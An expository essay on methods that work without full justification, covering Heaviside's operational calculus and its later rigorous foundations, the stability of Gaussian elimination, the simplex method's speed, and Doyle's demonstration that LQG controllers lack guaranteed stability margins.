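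Heaviside found a value for √p by comparing his result with a known solution. The same problem had already been solved by other means, using Joseph Fourier's theory of heat, which gave a current of V₀√(S/(πRt)). For the two results to agree, √p applied to a voltage of 1 must equal 1/√(πt). Dead Reckonings relates that Heaviside then declared this to be true in general and used it in other problems. He was generalising from one case, but the generalisation was a good one. The rule that 1/pⁿ becomes tⁿ/n! gives the same value for n = −½ if factorials are extended to fractions in the standard way, which makes (−½)! equal to √π. Heaviside later gave a derivation along these lines.

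In 1894 he showed the method to the engineer John Perry, who was revising Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth. Kelvin had treated the Earth as a hot block cooling through a flat face, and had worked out its age from how quickly the temperature rises with depth. With half a differentiation the formula takes a few lines, and Perry's data give 103 million years. Perry wanted to know what would happen if the interior conducted heat better than the crust. Heaviside reported that Perry had got the exact solution in a few lines as well, when the usual methods might have cost him days. (The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. The formula was right about the block, but the block was a poor model of the Earth.)

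### Series that never settle down

The cable problems often produced two series for the same current. For one type of line, Dead Reckonings gives a current proportional to

1 − x + (1·3/(2!)²)x² − (1·3·5/(3!)²)x³ + …,

where x is proportional to the time since switching on. This series converges, which means that its running total gets as close as one likes to the true value. The other series is

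(1/√(2πx))[1 + 1/(8x) + 1²·3²/(2!(8x)²) + 1²·3²·5²/(3!(8x)³) + …].

It diverges. However large x is, the terms eventually grow without limit, and the total goes to infinity.

At x = 4 the true value is 0.2070. The convergent series is almost useless for computing this by hand, because its terms grow to about 87 before they shrink, and it takes 24 of them to get within 0.001. The divergent series gets that close in three terms. Its terms shrink up to the ninth and then grow, so it is best to stop near the smallest term. The error from stopping there is smaller at later times.

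Heaviside wrote that he at first believed any divergent series was infinite and therefore nonsense. Then he saw that the physicist George Stokes used some whose terms alternated in sign. George Boole's textbook on differential equations allowed this but excluded series whose terms were all positive, like the second one above. Heaviside calculated examples and found that these worked equally well. He admitted that the method sometimes failed "in a marked manner" and that he could not properly explain it. He thought mathematicians would have to produce a larger theory that covered both kinds of series.

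### The referees and the dinner

The Royal Society received Heaviside's *On Operators in Physical Mathematics. Part I* in December 1892 and printed it in its *Proceedings*. A second part followed in 1893. The history of mathematics website MacTutor quotes a line from the second part: "Mathematics is an experimental science, and definitions do not come first, but later on."

The Society sent the third part to a referee, the mathematician William Burnside. *Referee's report by William Burnside* (1894), nine handwritten pages, criticises the mathematical method and advises against publication. Burnside also wanted Heaviside to remove a remark about "Quaternian professors" that might offend. The Society suggested that Heaviside withdraw the paper. According to the Society's catalogue, his reply, *Letter from Oliver Heaviside, on his paper 'On operations in physical mathematics'*, firmly rejects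 the idea that the paper was not worth printing, but says he would prefer to publish it elsewhere if the decision stood. He later included a much shortened version in *Electromagnetic Theory*.

The operators were probably not the main trouble, since they were an old idea and the Society had already printed two papers full of them. Dead Reckonings blames the divergent series. Burnside had some reason for caution in any case. In one of the printed papers, Heaviside had taken a series that was true for numbers and replaced the number with an operator, the same kind of step that works in the coil problem. This gave him a new formula for e^(−x). In 1899 he reported that the formula was wrong and that its failure had led him to the right one.

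Heaviside's best-known reply to his critics dates from November 1894. He conceded that the logic of his operators was not plain, but asked whether he should refuse his dinner because he did not fully understand digestion. In the seldom-quoted passage that follows, he wrote that a physicist may use unrigorous processes if he satisfies himself "by the application of tests" that the results are accurate, and that he should remember he may be wrong. Heaviside followed this rule by checking his series with long numerical calculations and putting his solutions back into the original equations.

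This seems a fair defence of the answers he had tested, but a weaker defence of the method. Success on familiar problems is little evidence that a method will work on unfamiliar ones, and Heaviside kept applying his to new problems. He more or less accepted the point. He said that at this stage he was concerned with "the How, rather than the Why", and that a complete understanding would need a theory of why some ways of working succeed and others do not. He thought that explorers should go first and that mathematicians could supply this theory afterwards. In his view, insisting on proof at every step would have stopped most mathematical physics.

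His case also fits poorly with a common philosophical account of how mathematics applies to the world, in which we match a physical system with a mathematical structure. In the 1890s nobody could have said exactly what structure a resistance operator belonged to. In *Applying Unrigorous Mathematics*, McCullough-Benner (2022) uses Heaviside's generalised Ohm's law to argue for an account based on the inferences people draw with the mathematics. This account fits Heaviside well, because he relied on a practised sense of which inferences were safe in a circuit.

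### Why p can behave like a number

The mathematician Thomas Bromwich published one of the first two satisfactory explanations in 1916, and the German engineer Karl Willy Wagner independently produced the other at about the same time. Differentiating the function e^(pt) is the same as multiplying it by the number p. Bromwich used an integral over complex numbers to write a suddenly applied voltage as a combination of functions of this form. Inside the integral, p is an ordinary number, so all of Heaviside's algebra is legitimate there.

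For the coil, the expression inside the integral is Ee^(pt)/(p(R + Lp)). By a standard theorem, the integral depends only on the points where this expression becomes infinite, p = 0 and p = −R/L. The first contributes E/R and the second −(E/R)e^(−Rt/L). These are the two terms of the expansion theorem, so Bromwich's integral explains why Heaviside's shortcut works. It also explains one of the shortcut's failures. If the coil has no resistance, the two points merge at p = 0 and Heaviside's formula divides by zero, but the integral still gives the correct current, Et/L, which grows steadily.

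Carson reached a similar result without complex numbers. He multiplied the unknown current by e^(−pt) and added up the product over all later times:

∫₀^∞ e^(−pt) i(t) dt = E/(p(R + Lp)).

The task is then to find the current that makes this true. The integral on the left is the Laplace transform of i. *On the role of Giovanni Giorgi in the history of operational methods* (2026) recounts how the German mathematician Gustav Doetsch made this transform the standard basis of the subject in the 1930s. Giorgi, an Italian engineer, had worked for years on rigorous foundations of his own because he admired Heaviside's results. The transform's theory is now secure enough that *A Formalization of the Laplace Transform and Its Inversion in Lean 4* (Goldberg and Vinciguerra, 2026) sets it out in a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

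The Laplace transform also shows exactly what Heaviside had left out. If F(p) is the transform of f, then the transform of its rate of change is

pF(p) − f(0).

The second term is the starting value that disappeared when t + 3 became t. A student who uses the transform has to write this term down, so they can't forget the ampere already in the coil.

The proof by Laplace transform requires the transform's integral to be finite. A voltage that grew like e^(t²) would grow faster than e^(−pt) decays, whatever the value of p, so it would have no Laplace transform. But the current one second after switching on depends only on the voltage during that second, and not on how the voltage grows later, so the restriction comes from the method of proof rather than from the circuit.

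### Division without an integral to infinity

In the 1950s the Polish mathematician Jan Mikusiński removed the restriction by making division itself respectable. *Difference-differential fields of continuous functions* (2025) sets out his construction. He defined the product of two functions f and g as

∫₀ᵗ f(t − τ)g(τ) dτ.

Under this definition, multiplying f by the constant function 1 gives the integral of f from 0 to t, so integration is a kind of multiplication. Edward Titchmarsh proved that such a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Whole numbers have the same property, which allows people to form fractions from them. Mikusiński formed fractions of functions in the same way and defined p as 1 divided by that constant function, without having to integrate to infinity.

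It follows from his definition that

pf = f′ + f(0),

where f′ is the rate of change of f, and f(0) is a bare number, which in this system is a different thing from a constant function. So p is not quite differentiation. It is differentiation together with a record of the starting value, and for that reason p and 1/p do cancel in either order. Heaviside had the right algebra, and a slightly wrong idea of what his symbol stood for.

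Jeffreys and Dalzell, in *On the Heaviside operational calculus*, had avoided the same difficulty more simply by taking integration from a fixed starting point as the basic operation and proving their theorems from it.

### The impulse and the larger family of functions

The sudden kick of voltage was also puzzling. Heaviside got it by applying p to the step function, which is 0 before t = 0 and 1 afterwards. The step's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has no slope. Yet the kick must be so strong at that instant that its total effect is 1. No ordinary function behaves like this. Physicists still used it freely, especially after Paul Dirac made it part of quantum mechanics in the late 1920s as the delta function.

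The French mathematician Laurent Schwartz supplied the theory in the 1940s. He stopped asking what value the kick has at each moment. Instead he defined it by what it does when one multiplies it by a smooth function φ, which is zero outside some limited stretch of time, and adds up the result. Integration by parts moves the differentiation from the step to φ and changes the sign:

−∫₀^∞ φ′(t) dt = φ(0).

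The derivative of the step is therefore the object that picks out the value of φ at zero. Schwartz called such objects distributions, and every distribution has a derivative. *Global Analysis* (2026) presents his theory as a rigorous ordering of ideas already in Heaviside's calculus.

There is no general way to multiply two distributions. The square of the delta function, for example, has no meaning in Schwartz's theory. It does have a meaning in later theories that use Robinson's infinitely large and small numbers. *An improved setting for generalized functions* (2021) explains that in these theories the delta function can take an infinite value at points near zero. Mathematicians are still working on the connections between distributions and operational calculus. In *An elementary purely algebraic approach to generalized functions and operational calculus*, Lomadze (2016) derived a large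 class of Schwartz's distributions from a small part of Mikusiński's system, and offered the result as a simpler foundation for Heaviside's rules.

### Circuits where the rules fail

The divergent series took longer to explain than the rest of the method. *Notes on the Heaviside Operational Calculus* (1930), a Bell Laboratories paper, credits Bromwich and Wagner with removing "whatever mystery" had surrounded the operator, but still lists these series among the topics that needed clearer treatment.

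Expanding in rising powers of p can give a circuit's behaviour after a long time because the transform near p = 0 often determines that behaviour. For the coil, the expansion gave the final current, E/R, and missed only a term proportional to e^(−Rt/L), which dies away. In a circuit with no resistance, an oscillation may never die away. For a coil and a capacitor without resistance, in units that make the operator 1/(p² + 1), the expansion is 1 − p² + p⁴ − …, which gives a constant capacitor voltage of 1. The true voltage is 1 − cos t, which oscillates between 0 and 2 for ever. Real telegraph cables have resistance, which is a large part of why Heaviside's rule worked so well for him.

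All these justifications also assume that the parts of the circuit stay the same over time. If the resistance varies, the algebra itself is false, because differentiating a product gives two terms:

p(Rf) = R(pf) + (pR)f.

A carbon microphone, the kind telephones used for about a century, changes its resistance as the speaker talks. An engineer could write i = E/(R + Lp) for a circuit containing one and expand it as Heaviside did, but the usual formula would give the wrong current.

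## Gaussian elimination and the simplex method: reliable in practice, unsafe in the worst case

Heaviside got right answers without a proof, whereas Gaussian elimination, the standard way for a computer to solve a set of linear equations, is easy to prove correct in exact arithmetic. Mathematicians have also proved that rounding errors can ruin its answers. In practice they almost never do, and after more than sixty years the reason is still only partly clear. The simplex method, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, has a similar history, except that the theoretical risk is slowness instead of wrong answers.

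### Elimination and rounding

To solve the equations

x + 2y = 8
3x + y = 9,

subtract three times the first from the second. The x disappears and leaves −5y = −15, so y is 3, and the first equation then gives x = 2. With n equations in n unknowns, a computer removes the first unknown from every equation below the first, then the second unknown from every equation below the second, and so on. The last equation then has only one unknown, and the computer works back up from there.

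Computers usually keep about 16 significant digits of each number, so they round nearly every result. To see how this can go wrong, suppose that a machine keeps only three digits and has to solve

0.0001x + y = 1
x + y = 2.

Both unknowns are very close to 1. The machine subtracts 10,000 times the first equation from the second, which should leave −9,999y = −9,998. To three digits, both numbers round to −10,000, so the machine gets y = 1. The first equation then becomes 0.0001x = 0, which gives x = 0. The second equation's coefficients were too small to affect numbers near 10,000, so rounding discarded them.

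Exchanging the two equations first would have prevented this. The machine would then have subtracted 0.0001 times x + y = 2 from the other equation and gotten y = 1 and x = 1. Partial pivoting turns this exchange into a rule. Before removing an unknown, the computer finds the remaining equation in which that unknown has the largest coefficient, ignoring signs, and uses that equation to remove it from the others. This keeps every multiplier between -1 and 1.

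The growth factor measures how much the coefficients grow during elimination: it is the largest coefficient that appears at any stage, divided by the largest in the original equations. In the three-digit example it is 9,999 without the exchange and 1 with it. In 1961 the English mathematician James Wilkinson proved that rounding makes elimination unstable only if the growth factor is large. *Large Growth Happens* (Spielman and Yu, 2026) describes the usual limit on the error as a product of four quantities. Three affect essentially every method: the precision of the arithmetic, a power of n, and the condition number, which measures how sensitive the solution is to small changes in the equations. The fourth is the growth factor, which depends on how the elimination is done.

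With partial pivoting, each step changes each coefficient by at most the size of the largest one so far, so the largest can at most double. Elimination takes n − 1 steps, so the growth factor is at most 2^(n−1).

### Wilkinson's example

Wilkinson found equations that reach this limit. For n = 4, with unknowns a, b, c and d, the left-hand sides are

```
 a              + d
-a  + b         + d
-a  - b  + c    + d
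-a  - b  - c    + d
```

To remove the first unknown, the computer adds the first row to each row below it. It has no reason to exchange rows, because all the candidates have size 1. The middle columns stay as they were, but the coefficients of d, in the last column, double below the first row. The same thing happens at the next two steps:

| Last column | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
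| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The growth factor is 8, or 2³. For 60 equations it is 2⁵⁹, about 6 × 10¹⁷, which is too large to hold exactly in 16 digits. If the bottom-right coefficient is changed from 1 to 1.5, the last entry should become 2⁵⁹ + 0.5, but the computer rounds off the 0.5 during the calculation and gets 2⁵⁹ in both cases. It therefore gives the same answer for both sets of equations, although the 59th unknown differs between the two correct solutions by about a quarter of the value of the 60th.

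Lloyd Trefethen (2026), in *Instability of Gaussian elimination is exponentially rare (proof of partial result)*, gives a slightly milder example, with 50 equations and −0.9 in place of −1. Elimination loses about 12 of the 16 digits. A slower method called QR factorisation loses almost none, so the equations are not unusually sensitive. The loss persists when the coefficients change by around 10⁻¹⁴, so it does not depend on their exact values.

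### Trillions of systems and three reports of failure

In the 1940s several mathematicians, including John von Neumann, expected rounding errors in elimination to grow exponentially. According to Spielman and Yu, standard precision is provably enough for only about 50 equations, yet people now routinely solve systems with tens of thousands. Urschel (2026), in *On the Growth Factor of Random Matrices*, notes that elimination is the standard solver in nearly every programming language. Trefethen estimates that computers have solved trillions of systems this way, and he knows of only three reports of instability.

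*Entry growth in Gaussian elimination* (Shah and Urschel, 2026) describes two cases of exponential growth. Wright found it in two-point boundary-value problems, where an engineer knows something about the solution at each end of an interval, such as a beam supported at both ends. The growth factor approached 2^(n/2), although no row had more than three non-zero coefficients. Foster found exponential growth in Volterra integral equations, where a quantity's present value depends on its accumulated past. Each equation then involves all the earlier values, so the coefficients fill the triangle below the diagonal, as in Wilkinson's example.

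So bad cases also occur outside the matrices that mathematicians invent. Shah and Urschel also constructed matrices with at most three non-zero entries in each row and column whose growth factor is multiplied by about 1.618 with each added equation, reaching about 2 × 10¹² at 60 equations. Large engineering problems often have very few non-zero coefficients, and this result shows that having few of them does not prevent large growth factors.

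Moderate growth is less worrying. *Large growth factors in Gaussian elimination with pivoting* presents matrices from applications that, for n equations, have a growth factor of at least n/2 whatever pivoting order the computer uses. With a thousand equations, a growth factor of 500 means losing fewer than three digits of accuracy. The same paper shows that large growth need not cause a large error in a particular solution.

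A worried user can also check the solution by putting it back into the equations, as Heaviside did with his currents. The check takes about n² multiplications and elimination about n³/3, so for 10,000 equations elimination takes more than three thousand times as many. The user can instead switch to QR factorisation, or to complete pivoting, which searches all the remaining coefficients for the largest one rather than just those in a single column. Both take longer than partial pivoting, and most people stay with partial pivoting because it is fast and has rarely failed.

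### Why large growth might be rare

In 1990 Trefethen and Robert Schreiber looked for an explanation in the average case. They filled matrices with independent random numbers from the normal distribution and measured the growth factor, which typically rose only as a modest power of n. Later experiments by Alan Edelman suggested a growth factor of about √n. For 10,000 equations that would be 100, enough to lose two digits out of 16.

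They also proposed a reason. Trefethen recalls that they observed that, for many kinds of starting matrix, the entries look more and more like normally distributed random numbers after a few steps. If so, elimination may turn most matrices into something like the random ones on which it does well. They examined the form of the correction at each step, in which the computer subtracts multiples of one row from all the rows below.

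Subtracting multiples of one row from the others can undo growth as well as cause it. Suppose the row being subtracted has become much larger than the others. After the subtraction, the rows below are all nearly multiples of it. At the next step the computer subtracts a multiple of one of these rows from the rest, and most of the large part cancels. This doesn't happen in Wilkinson's example because the large numbers are all in the last column, which the computer doesn't use to choose a row until the end. Sustained growth therefore plausibly needs a special arrangement, but this doesn't prove that such arrangements are rare.

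Proofs took much longer. Huang and Tikhomirov (2022), in *Average-case analysis of the Gaussian Elimination with Partial Pivoting*, proved that for a large n-by-n matrix of independent normally distributed entries, the growth factor is at most a fixed power of n with probability close to one. The number of extra digits the computer needs is then proportional to the logarithm of n, rather than to n as in the worst case.

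Their theorem does not specify the power of n, which matters because if it were 6, a thousand equations could still lose 18 digits. The theorem also applies only when n is large enough, and it gives no threshold. The part about rounded arithmetic is weaker still. Huang and Tikhomirov bound the chance that rounding makes elimination fail, or changes the order of the rows, by the eighth root of the rounding error multiplied by n raised to a power greater than 1. At standard precision the eighth root is about 1/100, so for a hundred equations or more the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. They expect the true probability to be far smaller. The theorem also covers only one kind of random matrix, and few engineers will ever need to solve a system of that kind.

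Urschel has since removed the first limitation by proving that the growth factor of such matrices is rarely much larger than √n. As n grows, the probability that it exceeds √n by a factor of any fixed positive power of n, however small, eventually falls faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n. The proof settles a conjecture that Trefethen made in 1995 and later backed with a $1,000 prize.

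Spielman and Yu proved that the chance of a given growth factor in Gaussian elimination falls more slowly than exponentially as the growth factor rises. Experiments had suggested an exponential fall, which was widely believed, and Trefethen and Schreiber thought the evidence left "little doubt" about it. Spielman and Yu don't see their result as a reason to stop using the method, because the probability of a large growth factor is still tiny. But the result shows that experiments can reveal little about events that almost never happen, even in a procedure this simple.

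### The matrices that people actually meet

Matrices that arise in practice are not drawn from a normal distribution, so a theorem about random matrices may not apply to them. *Randsvd Matrices with Large Growth Factors* (2020) concerns another class of random matrices, for which the growth factor is large, so randomness alone does not make elimination safe.

Trefethen argues that the dangerous region must be very small, because thousands of applications have produced trillions of matrices over half a century and all of them missed it. He rejects the suggestion by some numerical analysts that matrices from real problems have special properties that keep them out of the region. In his view, the results for random matrices explain the success of elimination by showing that dangerous matrices are rare, though they could never guarantee it, since bad matrices might have turned up unusually often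 in practice.

The argument is persuasive about most applications, but less so about any one of them. The trillions of systems are not independent trials, because an engineer who solves one boundary-value problem will usually solve many more like it. Much of one person's work can therefore fall within a tiny region of the space of all matrices. Wright's problems were of this kind, and elimination would have a different reputation if they had been as common as the equations of structural engineering.

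Trefethen suggests that the stability of elimination might resemble a gas law, whose justification is "statistical, but overwhelming". He concedes that people may not understand the mechanics of elimination well enough to make the comparison. Physicists have reason to expect disorder in a gas because its molecules constantly collide. The stirring that Trefethen and Schreiber observed could be a similar reason to expect disorder in elimination, but nobody has proved that it happens to the matrices engineers use.

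For Gaussian elimination, numerical analysts have four of the five things that a user may know about a method. They know the steps, the proof that the steps are correct, many of the matrices on which rounding ruins the answer, and what a different pivoting rule would do. They have only part of the other, an explanation of why the method does so well on the inputs that people meet. Nobody chose those inputs to suit the method, whereas a teacher did choose the problems on the worksheet for multiplying by 11. The same puzzle later arose on a much larger scale with neural networks.

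### Walking from corner to corner

Linear programming means making a linear quantity as large or as small as possible under linear constraints. Suppose a workshop earns 3 for each table and 2 for each chair. Each day it can make at most three tables and at most three chairs, with no more than four items in total. If x is the number of tables and y the number of chairs, the possible plans fill a five-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 3).

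Some corner always gives the best plan in a bounded region like this. The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. Here it can go from (0, 0), which earns nothing, to (3, 0), which earns 9, and then to (3, 1), which earns 11. The next corner, (1, 3), earns only 9, so the method stops. Since the region has no dents, a corner that earns more than its neighbours earns more than every other plan.

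The American mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex method in the 1940s. It grew out of wartime logistics, according to *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025), and from the beginning users found that the number of steps was at most a modest multiple of the problem's size. A large problem can have an enormous number of corners, but the method usually visits very few of them.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that it can also visit all of them. They used a slightly squashed cube. In three dimensions, one version is to make z as large as possible when

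0 ≤ x ≤ 1
x/4 ≤ y ≤ 1 − x/4
y/4 ≤ z ≤ 1 − y/4.

The best corner is (0, 0, 1), one edge away from (0, 0, 0). Suppose the method starts at (0, 0, 0) and at each step switches one variable from one of its limits to the other, choosing the first of x, y and z that gives an improvement. Then z takes the values 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1, improving at every step, and the method visits all eight corners. In 60 dimensions it would need 2⁶⁰ − 1 steps, which would take more than 36 years at a billion steps a second.

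Klee and Minty's result was about Dantzig's original rule for choosing an edge. Mathematicians have since found similarly slow problems for almost every major rule, though a problem that is slow for one rule tends not to be slow for others. *U-Examples* (2026) describes a tilted cube in 12 dimensions on which Dantzig's rule takes 4,095 steps. Picking the edge with the greatest improvement takes one step, and choosing at random among the improving edges takes about 20. Rescaling the constraints, which leaves the problem itself unchanged, reduces Dantzig's rule to 23 steps. Nobody knows whether any rule keeps the number of steps below a fixed power of the problem's size on every problem.

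The simplex method's slowness is less dangerous than elimination's loss of accuracy, because a user can see that the method has not finished and can try another pivot rule. When elimination loses 12 digits, the computer still returns an answer at the usual speed, and nothing looks wrong unless someone checks.

### Adding a little noise

In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation of the simplex method's speed, called smoothed analysis. An opponent chooses the worst linear program they can think of, and then a small random number, drawn from a bell curve, is added to each coefficient and limit in the constraints. Spielman and Teng proved that the average number of steps the method then takes is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. The programs that make the method very slow therefore depend on precise values, and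 small random changes are usually enough to make them faster to solve. Averaging over completely random programs would have been much less informative, because it would have destroyed the structure of the opponent's problem.

The first bound was enormous. For d variables and n constraints it was proportional to

σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶.

With 10 variables, 20 constraints and noise of 0.01, the bound comes to about 10²²⁷ steps. A problem of that size has at most 184,756 corners, so visiting them all would take far fewer steps than the bound. The theorem was evidence about how the number of steps grows, but it gave no useful estimate of running time.

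Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, reduced the bound to

σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4).

For the same example, the bound is now about 38,000 times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Making the noise σ four times smaller roughly doubles the bound. Bach and Huiberts also found problems on which every version of the simplex method needs a number of steps that grows almost as fast as the bound when σ shrinks, so the bound's dependence on the noise is close to the best possible. But they proved the bound for a method they designed for the purpose, which chooses its path partly at random, and not for the rules in commercial software.

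Smoothed analysis also applies to elimination. Urschel proved that with a little noise added to any matrix, the growth factor rarely exceeds a bound slightly larger than a power of n. The bound grows as the noise shrinks, so it is consistent with Trefethen's matrix of 50 equations, where changes of 10⁻¹⁴ were too small to help.

### Real problems are not random perturbations

*Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why treating a real linear program as an ideal one plus noise does not work well, even though most measurements contain some error.

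Most coefficients in a practical linear program are exactly zero, often more than 99.9% of them. A factory's steel constraint has a zero for every product that contains no steel, and measurement error doesn't change those zeros. The usual theory adds noise to them anyway. One could disturb only the nonzero coefficients, but the rule that takes the first improvement in the list would still follow the long path around the squashed cube after small changes to the cube's coefficients of one quarter.

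Another difficulty is that the theory gives better guarantees when there is more noise, while the software's makers advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible. Rounded data can make the software slower.

The coefficients also depend on one another. Bach and colleagues cite a well-known test problem that has a constraint with coefficients such as 717.562256, which look like measurements. When researchers changed each of these coefficients independently by as little as 0.1%, the old solution missed the constraint's limit of about 23 by 150% on average. Presumably the constraint contains large quantities that nearly cancel, so small independent changes to the coefficients produce a substantially different problem.

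These objections do not affect the mathematics, and smoothed analysis still explains why someone who hits a bad case can often escape it by changing the numbers slightly. But they weaken the claim that real problems are easy because real data are noisy. The same doubt applies to the results on elimination, because Wright's matrices consisted mostly of zeros and the theorems assume that the zeros are randomly changed too.

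Bach and colleagues propose starting with the software instead. They read manuals and source code, and interviewed people who write programs for solving linear problems. These programs rescale their inputs, accept solutions that violate a constraint slightly, and sometimes deliberately shift the limits of the constraints by a small amount. Under assumptions based on these practices, the researchers proved that a simplex method takes polynomial time on average. The noise in their proof comes from the program, so they don't have to assume that the input data is already noisy.

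If they are right, the method succeeds partly due to details that programmers added because they helped and theorists left out as incidental. That would be a better explanation than noisy data, because anyone can check the code for those details. But it does not yet explain how fast the method is, since a polynomial bound allows far more steps than users see. Bach and Huiberts still describe the roughly linear growth of the step count in practice as a major challenge for theory.

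## Optimal control: a proven optimum with no safety margin

Elimination and the simplex method work better than anyone can fully explain. Control engineers had the opposite problem in the 1970s, when some controllers they had proved optimal did badly in realistic trials.

A feedback controller measures what a machine is doing, compares this with what it should be doing, and acts on the difference. Someone balancing a broomstick on one palm does the same by watching which way the stick leans and moving the hand under it. Feedback can steady an unstable system and make a good system out of bad components, as Åström notes in *The Feedback Amplifier*. It can also make things worse. If the hand moves too little, the stick falls, and if it moves too far or too late, the stick swings wider and wider.

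Engineers call the controlled machine the plant, and they call the strength of the loop's reaction its gain. If a motor is 30% stronger than its data sheet specifies, the gain is 30% higher than the designer intended. A stability margin measures how far the real system can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the range over which the gain can change, and the phase margin is the extra delay the loop can tolerate, expressed as a fraction of a cycle. For a motion that repeats once a second, a phase margin of 60° is a delay of a sixth of a second.

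### An optimal regulator and an optimal estimator

By the late 1950s engineers had good graphical methods for machines with one input and one output. Aircraft and spacecraft have several of each, and a new theory was meant to let engineers calculate the best controller for them directly. According to *The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124* (Athans, 1984), two pairs of researchers independently developed the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design in 1961, and proving all the results rigorously took another decade. "Linear" describes the model of the machine, "quadratic" the quantity the designer wants to minimise, and "Gaussian" the random noise.

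An LQG controller has two parts. The first, the linear-quadratic regulator, chooses the command on the assumption that it knows the plant's complete state. For example, suppose that a quantity x grows at a rate equal to x when left alone, and that a command u adds to this rate:

x′ = x + u.

The designer wants x to stay small without large commands, and so minimises the total of qx² + u² over time. The weight q expresses how much errors matter compared with effort. The best rule is u = −kx, with

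k = 1 + √(1 + q).

If the real plant responds m times as strongly as the model, then x′ = (1 − mk)x, and x dies away whenever mk is greater than 1. Since k is never less than 2, the plant's gain can fall to just above half its modeled value or rise without limit, whatever weight the designer chose. The optimal controller has this safety margin even though the designer did not specify one.

The same holds for much larger plants. P. K. Wong proved the gain margin for several inputs at once in a 1975 master's thesis at MIT. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) also covered phase, showing that the regulator tolerates a phase change of up to 60° in every input.

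Sensors rarely measure the whole state, and their readings are noisy. The second part of the controller is therefore an estimator, the Kalman filter. It runs a copy of the model alongside the plant, compares the predicted reading with the actual one, and corrects its estimate by a multiple of the difference. The designer can calculate the best multiple from the strength of the noise. Under a theorem called the separation principle, the designer can work out the regulator and the estimator independently, and connecting them gives an optimal controller for the whole problem.

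Engineers had good reasons to like this method, some of which Bernhardsson and Åström list in *Control System Design*: it is automatic, it handles many inputs and outputs, it shows the limits of possible performance, and its regulator has good margins. It was natural to expect an optimal regulator combined with an optimal estimator to be robust too. The title of Safonov and Athans's paper may have encouraged this expectation by referring to "LQG regulators", though the abstract makes clear that the result applies to regulators that have access to the full state.

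Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall that Rosenbrock and McMorran had warned in 1971 that LQG theory ignored stability margins. By 1975 most doctoral students in control no longer studied the older methods, in which margins were central. The first realistic trials of LQG then gave disappointing results. In one classified study, an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in a simulation of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft concluded by recommending that designs based on "pure" theory be modified using common sense.

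### Doyle's example

Nobody had yet shown whether the full LQG controller had any guaranteed margin. John Doyle, then working for Honeywell, showed that it had none. The whole abstract of his paper, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), reads "There are none."

His plant has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and one sensor, which reads only the first:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w
x₂′ = x₂ + u + w
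y = x₁ + v.

Here w is a random disturbance of strength σ, and v is sensor noise of strength 1. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Tu (2017), in *no gain margins lqg*, works through the algebra that Doyle left out. The optimal regulator is

u = −f × (estimate of x₁ + estimate of x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q).

The estimator corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the actual and predicted readings, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10.

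Now suppose that the plant receives mu instead of u, while the estimator's copy of the model still uses u. The motion of the whole system is a mixture of terms of the form e^(st), the kind that Heaviside's expansion theorem also produced. The possible values of s are the roots of

s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + (200m − 184)s + (101 − 100m) = 0.

The motion dies away only if every root has a negative real part, which requires all the coefficients to be positive. The last coefficient is positive only if m is below 1.01, and the second-to-last only if m is above 0.92. So raising the gain by just over 1%, or lowering it by 8%, is enough to lose control.

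Doyle stopped at these two conditions, which were enough for his purpose. They are necessary but not sufficient, and the true lower limit is slightly worse. If a₁ is the coefficient of s and a₀ the last coefficient, stability also requires

16 × 66 × a₁ > a₁² + 16² × a₀.

At m = 0.93 the two sides are 2,112 and 2,052, so the system just passes. At m = 0.925 they are 1,056 and 2,177, and it fails. The controller therefore can't keep the plant stable if the gain falls by about 7%.

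The regulator alone would have been very safe here. With both variables measured perfectly, the characteristic equation is s² + (10m − 2)s + 1 = 0, and the system is stable for every m above 0.2. Adding the best possible estimator reduces the tolerated decrease in m from 80% to 7%, and the tolerated increase from unlimited to 1%.

The 1% comes from how the plant and controller behave when the reading is constant. A constant command u can hold this plant at a constant reading y = mu. When the reading is constant, the controller's command is 100/101 times y. If m is exactly 1.01, this is the command that holds the reading at y, so any offset persists. If m is larger, the offset grows.

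In general the upper limit is 1 + 1/(df), so larger weights make it smaller. With d and f at 10,000, it exceeds 1 by one part in a hundred million. Doyle pointed out that control engineers had often regarded these changes, penalizing the command less or assuming more noise in the plant, as ways of making a design less sensitive. Smaller weights don't help much either, because d and f are always greater than 4, which keeps the upper margin below 6.25%.

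The plant in the example is unstable, but Doyle added that stable plants could have the same problem. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a version in which the controller acts at fixed intervals, as a computer does. In that version, a gain increase of just 0.07% makes the system unstable.

### Noise is not model error

The LQG theorem is true, and Doyle did not dispute it. If the plant matches the model exactly and the noise is of the assumed kind, no controller has a lower average cost. People misunderstood "optimal", which applies only to one model and one cost. The cost in Doyle's example does not account for what happens at m = 1.02.

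The noise in the model probably made the mistake easier to make, because a designer who has allowed for random disturbances may feel that uncertainty has been dealt with. But the random disturbance w is independent of what the controller does, so it can shake a stable linear system without ever making it unstable. It cannot represent an error in the motor's strength, which causes a disturbance proportional to the command. A larger command then produces a larger error, which the controller measures and answers with another command, and this loop can make the system unstable.

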